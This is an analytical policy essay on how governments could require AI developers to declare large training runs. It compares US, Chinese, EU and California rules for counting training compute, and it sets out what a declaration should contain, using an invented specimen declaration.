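3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important software.

Trump's order uses a classified benchmark of how good models are at tasks such as breaking into computers, rather than the compute threshold in Biden's order. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

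The benchmark measures this danger more directly than compute does, but the NSA needs a model to test, so the benchmark cannot be used to decide which planned runs a company should declare. A company can ask about a model in development, but early in training the answer would be little more than a forecast. The company cannot easily make that forecast itself because the benchmark is secret. Wilson Sonsini also warns that this secrecy and the lack of a defined standard make it hard for companies to contest a decision.

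Under Biden's order, the government could receive reports months before a training run, when there was no model to test, whereas Trump's scheme would let officials examine a model in detail, but at most 30 days before other organisations receive it.

The order gives the government no power to hold a model back. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a passage from it that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Ropes & Gray (2026) argues that companies could still come to feel obliged to follow the scheme, because it creates review periods, a class of trusted partners and a clearinghouse for software flaws. That seems plausible, since a company would have a hard time justifying its decision to skip the review if criminals then used its model for a major attack.

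By early December 2026, Congress had not put either approach into law, and no federal law routinely required developers to declare training runs. The proposals that year included the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a draft called the Great American AI Act, and the American AI Security Act. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, describes Congress as seemingly unable to compromise on AI safety. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

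### China's filing system

China requires many generative AI services to undergo a check before release. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

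The provider submits a file to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews it and passes it to the national office. The file describes the model and the service, and includes the provider's own safety assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A technical standard from February 2024 called for at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions, and for people to check at least 4,000 samples of the training data. The test questions mostly concern unlawful or politically unacceptable content, rather than weapons or hacking.

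Providers are expected to complete the filing before they launch the service, so it works much like a licence to release and does not give notice of training. The Measures have no compute threshold and exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP and use the model internally without filing, but it would have to file for a public chatbot built on a far smaller model.

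China's filing system has some features that Western regulators might want. A filing contains more about training data than the EU's short notice or California's transparency report, and officials can demand further details of the data's sources and quantity. The regulator also publishes a list of services that have completed filing, which had reached 302 by the end of 2024. This is a working registry, but it covers services rather than training runs, so another government could not use it to learn how many large models Chinese companies were training.

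### Evaluators inside the company: AB 1

In November 2026, a California state report recommended measures that went further than SB 53. They included independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report also recommended powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2023 Carnegie proposal for a national registry, was one of the report's four outside advisers.

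On 7 December, legislators introduced two bills based partly on these recommendations. AB 1, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would amend SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25 operations. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB*, a detailed reading of both bills, that AB 1 would also place independent evaluators inside the companies. Washenko (2026) notes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would extend the law to more companies and more of the development process.

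Evaluators who work inside a company could learn of a planned run without waiting for a formal notice. They might see staff reserving chips or preparing data, and notice if a plan changed. The amount of warning the state got would depend on what the evaluators had to report and how soon. They would also have to stay independent of the people they worked beside every day.

### SB 27's monthly accounts

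State senator Josh Becker introduced the second bill, SB 27, as the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would require large developers to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide their compute among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.

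The reports would also support powers beyond disclosure. The Office of Emergency Services could cap the compute that a company spends on building more capable systems, and set a floor for the share it spends on reducing risk. It could also make a company wait before using a new model in-house to automate AI research. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News reports that every quarter the office would review the cap on self-improvement and the waiting period before a company uses a new model to train others.

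Both bills are still proposals, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Becker said SB 27 would apply to the five fastest-moving companies, without naming them, and that the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided. Mowshowitz supports both bills, but a year earlier would not have endorsed one like SB 27 for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. Some OpenAI employees have also welcomed the bills. One, who writes as Roon, liked AB 1 but worried about caps on fractions of compute.

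A monthly account would have a large advantage over a notice for each run, because splitting a large run into smaller ones to stay under a threshold, as Russia did with its military exercises, would not change the company's total compute for the month.

Officials can learn little about any particular run from a company's total compute use. Suppose a company has 100,000 recent chips working at 40% utilisation, enough for about 10^26 FLOP in a 30-day month. It reports that 50% of its compute went to research and development, 40% to customers and 10% to risk mitigation. If officials also know the total, they can work out that research and development used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but not whether that was half of one enormous run or hundreds of small experiments. If they know only the percentages, the company could double its chips and still report 50%.

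The account would also arrive only after a run had started. A run that started on 1 March would first appear in the March figures, which the company could not complete until April, when a month-long run would already be over. Monthly accounts would therefore work better for long runs than for short ones.

Evaluators would have to decide what belongs in each category. A company that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests could call the work risk mitigation. If the same training also makes the model better at following complicated instructions, the work is research and development too. Under a cap, the company would have a strong reason to label it risk mitigation.

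## Counting the compute of a single training run

The monthly accounts in California's SB 27 would cover everything a large developer computes. A threshold for a single model applies to a narrower total, so companies and regulators have to agree on which computation counts toward that model. Defensible totals for the same project can differ by more than a factor of two.

### Where a run starts and stops

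A small training run is one computation that starts, works through its data and ends, but large runs are interrupted often. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues. Developers therefore save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and restart from the latest one after a failure. These restarts clearly belong to the same run. It is less clear whether a new run begins when a developer stops for a month, studies the results and resumes with different data.

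A training run that moves between data centres can still be counted correctly if someone adds up the compute used at each site. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 recent chips reach 8 × 10^24 FLOP in about 11.6 days. If the run moves after six days to a site with 10,000 such chips, it needs another 11 days, but the total compute is the same. The European Commission lets developers calculate each period separately and sum the results. An authority that counted by site would record two runs of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP each.

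Compute is harder to count when a developer builds several versions of one model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then trains three copies separately for programming, medicine and conversation, using another 1 × 10^24 on each. The total is 9 × 10^24 for each version and 1.1 × 10^25 for the whole family. The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, which suggests counting 1.1 × 10^25. But its general rule is to count compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the medical training did not contribute to the programming version's. The guidelines do not settle which total the developer should compare with the 10^25 threshold.

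Reinforcement learning can also continue long after release, so the run may have no clear end. Erben and colleagues conclude that the idea of a discrete training run is "increasingly ambiguous".

### Which work belongs to the model

Erben and colleagues would presume that computation counts. In doubtful cases, they would count it if it directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

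They illustrate the rule with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the parameter updates would omit more than 99% of the compute. The search counts too because it produced positions that matched the program's skill at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different program. The same issue arises when language models are trained with reinforcement learning, where a model writes many attempts at a task before the training program adjusts its parameters.

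Synthetic data is material that a model generates for use in training. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate it if other developers could reuse the data, since it then resembles human-written text. They also doubt that anyone could audit this compute. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, and the companies behind many of them have not disclosed their compute.

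In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. Erben and colleagues would count the compute the teacher uses for this student but not the compute used to train the teacher, because nobody knows how much of the student's compute total to attribute to having a better teacher.

When a developer merges models that were specialised separately, Erben and colleagues would count any shared base once and add the compute used for the specialised training. But if a developer assembles ten separately trained models into a mixture-of-experts model, they would count only the largest of the ten. Ten models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore count as 2 × 10^24 FLOP, although training them took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, though they had seen no sign of developers doing so.

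Erben and colleagues would also exclude failed experiments, which they compare to general research. This is partly reasonable, because if experiments counted, a developer with wasteful researchers would report more compute than a rival for an equally capable model. But some experiments exist only to choose the settings for one large run, and these are hard to tell apart from general research.

To save paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. Close to a threshold, this could change which side a model falls on. For example, a developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for minor techniques could omit the minor techniques, which are 18% of the total, and report a model below 10^25 FLOP when the full figure is 1.1 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues accept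 such errors because thresholds usually differ by factors of ten.

### Commerce's proposal of 2024

The US Commerce Department's proposed rule in the Federal Register defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including pre-training and fine-tuning. The proposal required companies to declare any run above 10^26 operations.

Read literally, the proposal treats pre-training and reinforcement learning as separate runs. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would have had nothing to declare, although the model took 1.2 × 10^26 in total. Commerce could have replied that the whole sequence is also a process by which the model learns, and so counts as one run. The proposal supports either reading and has no rule for adding runs together.

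The definition covered failed experiments, which later rules handle less well. A failed experiment is also a process by which a model learns, so a company would have had to declare one above 10^26 operations even if it discarded the model. Generating synthetic data would not have counted, because it is not learning. The proposal also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Without such a convention, two companies could report figures that differ by a factor of two for identical runs.

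California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, included a separate threshold for later training. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the bill would have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

### The European guidelines of July 2025

The European Commission counts much more compute. Its general rule is that providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It also lists particular cases, and differs from Erben and colleagues on several.

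| Work | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Excluded if reusable | Included, with discarded samples |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded if reusable | Excluded |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training models that are then combined | Depends on the method | Included |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded |

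A company that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. But if it discards all of them as useless, it counts none of that compute, because that is a failed experiment. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public material. A company could therefore lower its count by publishing its synthetic data, though its rivals could then use it too.

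Distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 10^26 FLOP, keeps it in-house, and sells a student model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The teacher's training does not count towards the student's total, so the student appears well below the threshold. The Commission might answer that the student belongs to the teacher's lifecycle, because its guidelines name distillation as one of the techniques providers use to develop a model. That answer is hard to reconcile with the explicit exclusion of the teacher's training.

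Providers can use either method of estimation, but must count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Across 23 estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a company free to choose could pick the lower figure. They would require both and take the geometric mean, the square root of their product. For estimates of 9 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25, that gives about 1.06 × 10^25, just over the European threshold. (An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 1.05 × 10^25.)

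### When someone else modifies the model

A provider has to add its own later training to the model's total, while other companies that modify the model fall under the Commission's one-third rule. The Commission set that threshold relative to the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

A company that modifies a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would become a provider if the modification used more than about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the original compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. The threshold for this model would then be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, one-eightieth of the threshold for a company that knows the figure.

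One objection is that the one-third threshold is far too high. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions that quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of its compute. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with about 2% of the original compute. DeepSeek-R1's post-training greatly improved the model's reasoning but used about 20% of its total compute, or a quarter as much as the training before it. An outside company doing the same work would have stayed below the threshold.

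The Commission says the one-third figure is indicative and may change. A company that uses little compute to transform a model could still count as a provider, because the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That test is closer to what regulators care about, but a company can't apply it with confidence until after training the modified model.

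The rule also does not clearly cover a chain of modifications. If five companies in turn each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, none would exceed the threshold, yet the last model would have taken 3.7 times as much compute as the original.

### SB 53's addition rule

California's SB 53 closes the main gap in Commerce's definition by counting the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original run. In AGORA's copy of the text, the count also includes any "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model, so splitting the work into stages does not lower it.

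The law does not mention synthetic data, distillation or experiments. California could argue that generating data for a run is part of the computing for that run, since the law specifies what the total must include but not what it must exclude. A developer could argue that legislators would have listed data generation, as the preamble to the EU's AI Act does, if they had wanted it counted.

SB 53 has a different gap when two companies share the work. It defines a frontier developer partly by how much computing power that person has used, or intends to use, on the model. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The result is a frontier model, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer. The wording sensibly exempts a university that fine-tunes a very large open model on a few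 chips. In Europe, the second company would become a provider and have to notify the Commission, because it used half as much compute as the first.

### One project under each rule

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, 2 × 10^24 to generate private, reusable synthetic data and 3 × 10^24 for experiments that it discards. The American rules have a threshold of 10^26, but the table compares every total with 10^25 to show the effect of the counting rules alone.

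| Count | What goes in | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, stages separate | The largest stage | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Commerce, stages together | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Erben and colleagues | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| European Commission | The same, plus synthetic data | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| SB 53, literal reading | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
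| Everything | All four parts | 1.7 × 10^25 | Yes |

The model has to be declared in Europe but is far below the actual American thresholds. Multiplying every figure by ten would give the same answers in the last column for a threshold of 10^26.

For this project, the result depends on whether reinforcement learning is counted together with pre-training. If the company used 1 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning instead of 4 × 10^24, the result would depend on whether synthetic data is counted, because SB 53's total would fall to 9 × 10^24 while the Commission's would be 1.1 × 10^25.

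A narrow definition of reinforcement learning could have the same effect. Suppose the model's attempts at tasks took 3 × 10^24 of the original 4 × 10^24, and the parameter updates took the rest. If a rule counted only the updates as reinforcement learning, the run's total would be 9 × 10^24. SB 53 refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which seems to cover both, and the Commission's general rule clearly does.

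If the company reports 1.4 × 10^25 to the Commission and is off by the full 30% allowed, the true figure could be as low as 9.8 × 10^24. The company still has to notify, because the duty depends on its estimate.

### California's tests for a good definition

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, part of SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to favor definitions that are simple, can be applied early, and can be verified by outsiders. The department must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. It accepted public comments on the definitions until the end of May 2026.

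Counting each stage separately, as Commerce's proposal allows, is easy to do in advance, since a company knows the size of the stage it is about to start and doesn't have to add the compute of other stages. Verification is harder because the company decides where one stage ends and the next begins, and it can avoid a declaration by splitting the work into smaller stages.

SB 53's sum is only slightly more complicated. It is harder to apply in advance because a company may not decide how much reinforcement learning to do until it has seen the pre-trained model. But the company has to budget for chips anyway, and the law already covers compute that a developer "intends to use". The sum is hard for outsiders to check because they need either the model's size and the amount of training data, which companies often keep secret, or hardware records that show which model each chip was training.

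The European count is probably the best guide to what a model can do, but it meets California's tests least well. To forecast how much compute synthetic data will take, a company has to guess how much of the data it will discard. Erben and colleagues note that a developer might keep one sample in ten or one in a hundred, depending on its standards. The exclusions also require separate records for work that may share the same machines. Current tools cannot divide a chip's utilisation among processes running at the same time, so a company might need to set hardware aside for the work it has to count. Outsiders would then have to trust the company's labels, including its decision to call a batch of data a failed experiment.

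For this reason, Erben and colleagues advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques, and they prefer estimates from hardware, which include everything the chips do. That advice is hard to reconcile with their own exclusions for failed experiments and reusable data. It is difficult for a count to both follow each contribution to a model and rest on totals that outsiders can check.

For a duty that only requires notice, SB 53's sum seems the best of these compromises. It would be better if it explicitly included the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning and a rough estimate of the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If the sum included too much, the developer would have to do little more than file an unnecessary form.

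### Counting per developer or per period

A regulator could avoid most of these disputes by counting all of a developer's compute. The developer would estimate the total from its hardware, without having to decide which model benefited. Data Governance Signal describes reports under SB 27 in which research and development is a single category, which would probably include all four parts of the example project.

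This kind of count does well on all three of California's tests. A company usually knows months ahead how many chips it will have, the arithmetic is simple, and outsiders can at least estimate the size of a data centre. But it is a poor measure of any single model. A company that trained 20 small models with 10^24 FLOP each would reach 2 × 10^25, although none of them was near the European threshold. The rule would also need to treat a company and its subsidiaries as one developer. SB 53 includes affiliates when counting revenue but has no similar provision for compute.

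A developer's total must also be counted over a set period, and the choice of period can determine whether the total exceeds the threshold. If the example project's 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP were spread evenly over a year, each quarter would contain about 4.3 × 10^24. The project would fall below a threshold of 10^25 per quarter but exceed the same threshold per year. However, if the project ran from July to June and the law used calendar years, each calendar year would contain 8.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Counting over any twelve consecutive months would prevent this.

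Developer totals are therefore better for deciding who must keep records than for deciding which models to declare. A company whose training compute exceeded a yearly total could be required to keep a ledger of its training work and to declare any model whose own total passed the threshold. The ledger would also need to list the 3 × 10^24 FLOP of discarded experiments, although neither SB 53 nor the Commission clearly counts them towards the model. Without them, an inspector comparing the ledger with the hardware records would find almost a fifth of the project's compute unexplained.

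## What a declaration should contain

An authority can use an agreed compute figure to determine which runs a reporting duty covers, and the EU's basic notice requires little else. Officials can't tell from that figure when the model will be ready, where the company is training it or who will test it. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) lists eight kinds of information a company could share before a run.

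The list builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The companies promised to assess risks before and during training and to be open about how they do it. They also promised to give their home governments details too sensitive to publish, but did not agree on which details to give.

Belfield argues that the list would add little work because companies already hold all the information. This is convincing for dates, chips and security plans, which a company needs before it can start a run of this size, but less so for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, which a company will have only if it has kept its other promises.

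### Dates, compute and data

Governments would use the start and end dates mainly for scheduling. Testers need staff free when training ends, and cybersecurity agencies can help protect the company during the run. The start date is fairly reliable because the company has usually reserved its chips months ahead. The end date is much less reliable because it depends on chip utilisation and on how long the company continues reinforcement learning.

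A declaration should state the run's expected compute, which shows whether the run will cross a threshold. A company can estimate the compute for pre-training well, but its plans for reinforcement learning are less firm. *Certified Safe* would require applicants to specify the number of operations "with precision". That suits an approval system, where the regulator needs to know exactly what it is permitting. For a notification, a central estimate with a range is more honest because it shows the company's uncertainty.

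Belfield wants a description of the training data partly because biological sequences could give a model dangerous biological skills. Giving the percentage of biological data would be more useful than a yes or no, because officials would notice a model trained on 40% protein sequences, which the American threshold of 2023 did not cover. The description could also cover precautions against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to corrupt the model.

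The quality of the data also affects how much a company gets from its compute. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of a run at the American threshold, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions. The ratio may differ at full scale, but officials who know only the compute could badly underestimate a model trained on better data.

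Belfield's best argument for requesting several items is that officials can check them against one another. The short formula for training compute can be rearranged:

Parameters ≈ training compute ÷ (6 × training tokens)

A company that declares 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and 2 × 10^13 tokens has in effect disclosed that its model uses about 200 billion parameters for each token, even though Belfield's list does not include model size. Belfield also suggests comparing the figures with scaling laws, which imply a best combination of compute and data. This second check is looser, because developers often depart from that combination and train a smaller model on more data to make it cheaper to run.

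### Forecasts of capability

Belfield would also have companies declare how capable they expect the model to be, and whether it will approach any of their risk thresholds. This is probably the item governments most want, though it is also the least reliable on the list. If a company expects its model to be good at breaking into computers, officials can warn hospitals and banks before the model exists.

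Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use pre-training loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But this loss does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, which can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

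*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, makes a similar comparison over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pre-training loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages. The post also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. His claim is sweeping, but predicting particular abilities from loss is the weakest step in the forecast.

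Post-training methods also keep improving, so a forecast based on the previous model can be too low. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equal pre-training loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

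Outsiders have had trouble forecasting even the loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 of the company's models (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. Anyone extending the old trend would have expected about a seventh of the actual improvement. OpenAI presumably had better information, such as small trials of its new methods.

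This evidence is indirect, because none of these sources compares forecasts that developers wrote down before a run with the results. Declarations would make that comparison possible after a few years. Until then, a company should give its forecast as a range, explain the basis for it, and revise it once pre-training ends. It could also declare the loss it expects on a fixed set of text. Companies measure loss differently, so officials couldn't easily use it to rank them, but they could compare each company's forecast with its own result.

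### The site, the safeguards and the testers

Belfield asks for the location, ownership, computing power and energy source of the cluster. The location helps a government protect the site and be confident that it knows where large runs are taking place. Ownership shows whom to question, which matters when a developer rents its chips. A company knows all this before it starts, though it should list any reserve sites in case the run moves. The energy source is the weakest item because it has little to do with whether the model is dangerous. Belfield wants it for estimating emissions and hopes that comparisons will encourage cleaner power.

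In Seoul, the companies also promised to continue developing a model only if the remaining risk stays below their thresholds. A monitoring plan can make that promise specific by naming the checkpoints the company will test, the tests it will use and the result that would make it stop. The company can describe the plan accurately because it controls the plan, but officials cannot tell in advance whether the company will follow it.

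The plan should also cover what the company will tell the government if a test goes badly. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that developers share early signs of dangerous capabilities when they identify them, before deployment. Some existing promises are much looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that would "aim to" inform governments after a model had reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated risk. The evaluation scored this part of the company's policy at 50% because of such vague wording.

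A declaration should describe the company's security measures so that officials can judge whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model. Belfield suggests using the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A government could also use this information to offer help, because the highest level requires strict vetting and restrictions that most AI companies are not used to.

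The last item is which groups will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Companies often publish some of this after training. If they declare it beforehand, they can't quietly cut the testing time when a release is running late.

### Who should receive each item

Belfield proposes that companies publish a general assurance about security and give the details only to trusted bodies such as the home government. For most other items, Belfield lists the advantages and disadvantages of publication but doesn't take a side. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the items between those to publish and those to share only with trusted bodies.

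| Item | The public | The home government |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The expected quarter of completion | Exact dates |
| Compute | Whether the run exceeds the threshold | Estimate, range and method |
| Data | Broad types of data | Amounts, share of biological data, precautions against poisoning |
| Expected capability | Whether the model may reach a risk threshold | Forecasts, with their basis |
| Monitoring | A summary of the plan | Checkpoints, tests and stopping rules |
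| Cluster | Owner, region and energy source | Exact site and computing power |
| Security | An assurance that it meets the company's commitments | Security level and measures |
| Testers | Names and weeks allotted | The same, with resources and access |

Publishing exact dates would let schools and job centres prepare too, as Belfield points out, but it would also help competitors plan their own releases. Publishing only the quarter seems to give schools enough information to prepare.

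A declaration to an international body would probably have to contain less information than one to a home government. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what two national AI institutes should pass to an international network of such institutes. It advises against sharing test results before a model's release, sensitive proprietary details, or detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies. Companies that feared this information would leak might become less willing to cooperate with their own national institute.

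### What has to wait for a closing report

Some of the most useful information does not exist until the run is over. In a closing report, the company can state how much compute it used, what the tests found, and how it secures the finished parameters, including how many copies exist and who can access them. It can also explain where it departed from its plan. Officials also need reports on abandoned runs, because otherwise a company could avoid disclosing an alarming result by discarding the model.

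The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants companies to share a breakdown of the compute they used for pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research and serving customers. It would keep publication voluntary and limit new legal duties to subjects such as risk management and incidents. IFP notes that OpenAI published GPT-3's design, training recipe and data in 2020, but acknowledges that companies now disclose most of the information it wants only partially or not at all. A company with an unusually worrying model has the most reason to stay quiet, so a voluntary system is likely to miss the reports that matter most. A confidential report to the government would also burden the company less than the public disclosure IFP has in mind.

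If the company plans to use the model only in-house, the closing report may be the last document officials receive about it before that use begins. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures about such a model's capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. A short section of the closing report on planned internal use would cover the same topics.

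Companies will give vague forecasts if they expect a fine for every wrong one. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), addresses this problem in reports on how far companies have automated AI research, but its rules would work for training runs too. It would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, while protecting companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith. It would also give measurements that an auditor can check priority over companies' own estimates, and require companies to report important changes within four business days instead of waiting for the next quarterly filing.

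### Short notices and full ones

The EU's basic notice, which includes a compute estimate and the method used to produce it, is close to the minimum. *Certified Safe* would require much more, including a full specification of the model's architecture, its training data and everything else relevant to training or expected performance. Some draft treaties would go further and require developers to hand over training code.

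A short declaration is easier to agree on, especially for rivals. The 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile launch notices required only the planned date, launch area and impact area, and both sides have kept sending the notices. A short declaration also does less damage if someone steals it, and less of it goes out of date when the company changes its plans.

A full notice gives officials more to check and act on. If a company declares only a total of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, officials have nothing else in the notice to check that figure against, and they cannot use it to book testers or protect a data centre.

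The format of a declaration matters as well as its length. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) examined the first reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7-backed scheme in which organisations describe how they manage AI risks. The flexible format attracted a wide range of participants, but it made their reports hard to compare and left the purpose and audience unclear. These drawbacks may be acceptable in a voluntary scheme that needs to attract participants, but there is less reason to accept them when reporting is a legal duty. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that reporting requirements should be quite specific even where other rules for AI developers are broad principles.

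The best compromise seems to be a one-page form with fixed fields, followed by a fuller closing report. The form should contain what the company has already decided and what officials need before the run ends. Officials could ask for more where an answer looks odd, as the U.S. Department of Commerce planned to do by sending questions after each quarterly notice. The company can keep its architecture and code private unless an inspector has a reason to see them.

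### A specimen declaration

Wexcombe AI is an invented company that plans to train a general-purpose language model. Its confidential declaration to its home government might look like this.

| Item | Advance notification, 1 April 2027 | Closing report, 20 October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3 May to 29 June | 3 May to 6 July |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 to 28 July | 12 July to 4 September |
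| Chips | 60,000, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second | As planned |
| Utilisation | 40% in pre-training, 25% in reinforcement learning | 36% and 25% |
| Pre-training compute | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning compute | 3 × 10^25 FLOP (range 2 to 6 × 10^25) | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute for private synthetic data | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total compute | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP (range 1.5 to 1.9 × 10^26) | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
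| Pre-training data | 5 × 10^13 tokens, 0.2% biological sequences | As planned |
| Skill at computer intrusion | 30% to 50% on a fixed set of tasks, based on three smaller models | 38% after pre-training, 66% at the end |
| Monitoring | Test after pre-training, then every two weeks; restrict access above 60% | All tests done; 62% on 23 August, access restricted the next day |
| Site | One rented data centre, with owner and address attached | As planned |
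| Security | RAND level 3 | Level 3; two copies of the parameters, no known intrusion |
| Outside testers | Two organisations, six weeks each | One had six weeks, the other four |
| Departures from the plan | Not applicable | Slower pre-training; longer reinforcement learning, reported on 5 August; less outside testing |

Officials can check the notification as soon as it arrives. At 40% utilisation, 60,000 of these chips perform 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so 58 days of pre-training gives about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches the declared total. If Wexcombe had declared the same compute and chips but only 30 days, it would have needed 77% utilisation, well above the usual range of 20% to 60%. Officials would then have good reason to ask about undeclared chips. The check would not catch a company that invented a consistent set of figures.

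The closing report shows that Wexcombe predicted pre-training compute accurately but used more than twice as much reinforcement learning as planned, which took the total above the declared range. The model also became much better at computer intrusion than the company had forecast, and passed the level at which it had promised to restrict access. The update on 5 August was important because officials who had relied on the April forecast would have prepared for a less dangerous model. Officials would probably also want to know why Wexcombe then cut one group's testing time by two weeks.

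## When a run should be declared

Wexcombe sent its notification 32 days before training started. It could have done so months earlier, when it reserved its chips, or waited until the model was ready for customers. *AI Model Registries* notes that early registration gives regulators time to study a model before release, but that the developer can't yet report the model's capabilities or the compute used for fine-tuning.

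### Eight possible triggers

A law could tie the duty to declare a run to any one of several events. The table applies to a law that lets officials ask questions and offer help but not forbid the run.

| Event | What officials can still do | How clear the date is |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering chips | Estimate the company's future capacity and hire staff | Clear from invoices |
| Reserving a cluster | Help protect the site and ask about its purpose | Clear if the company rents, less so if it owns the chips |
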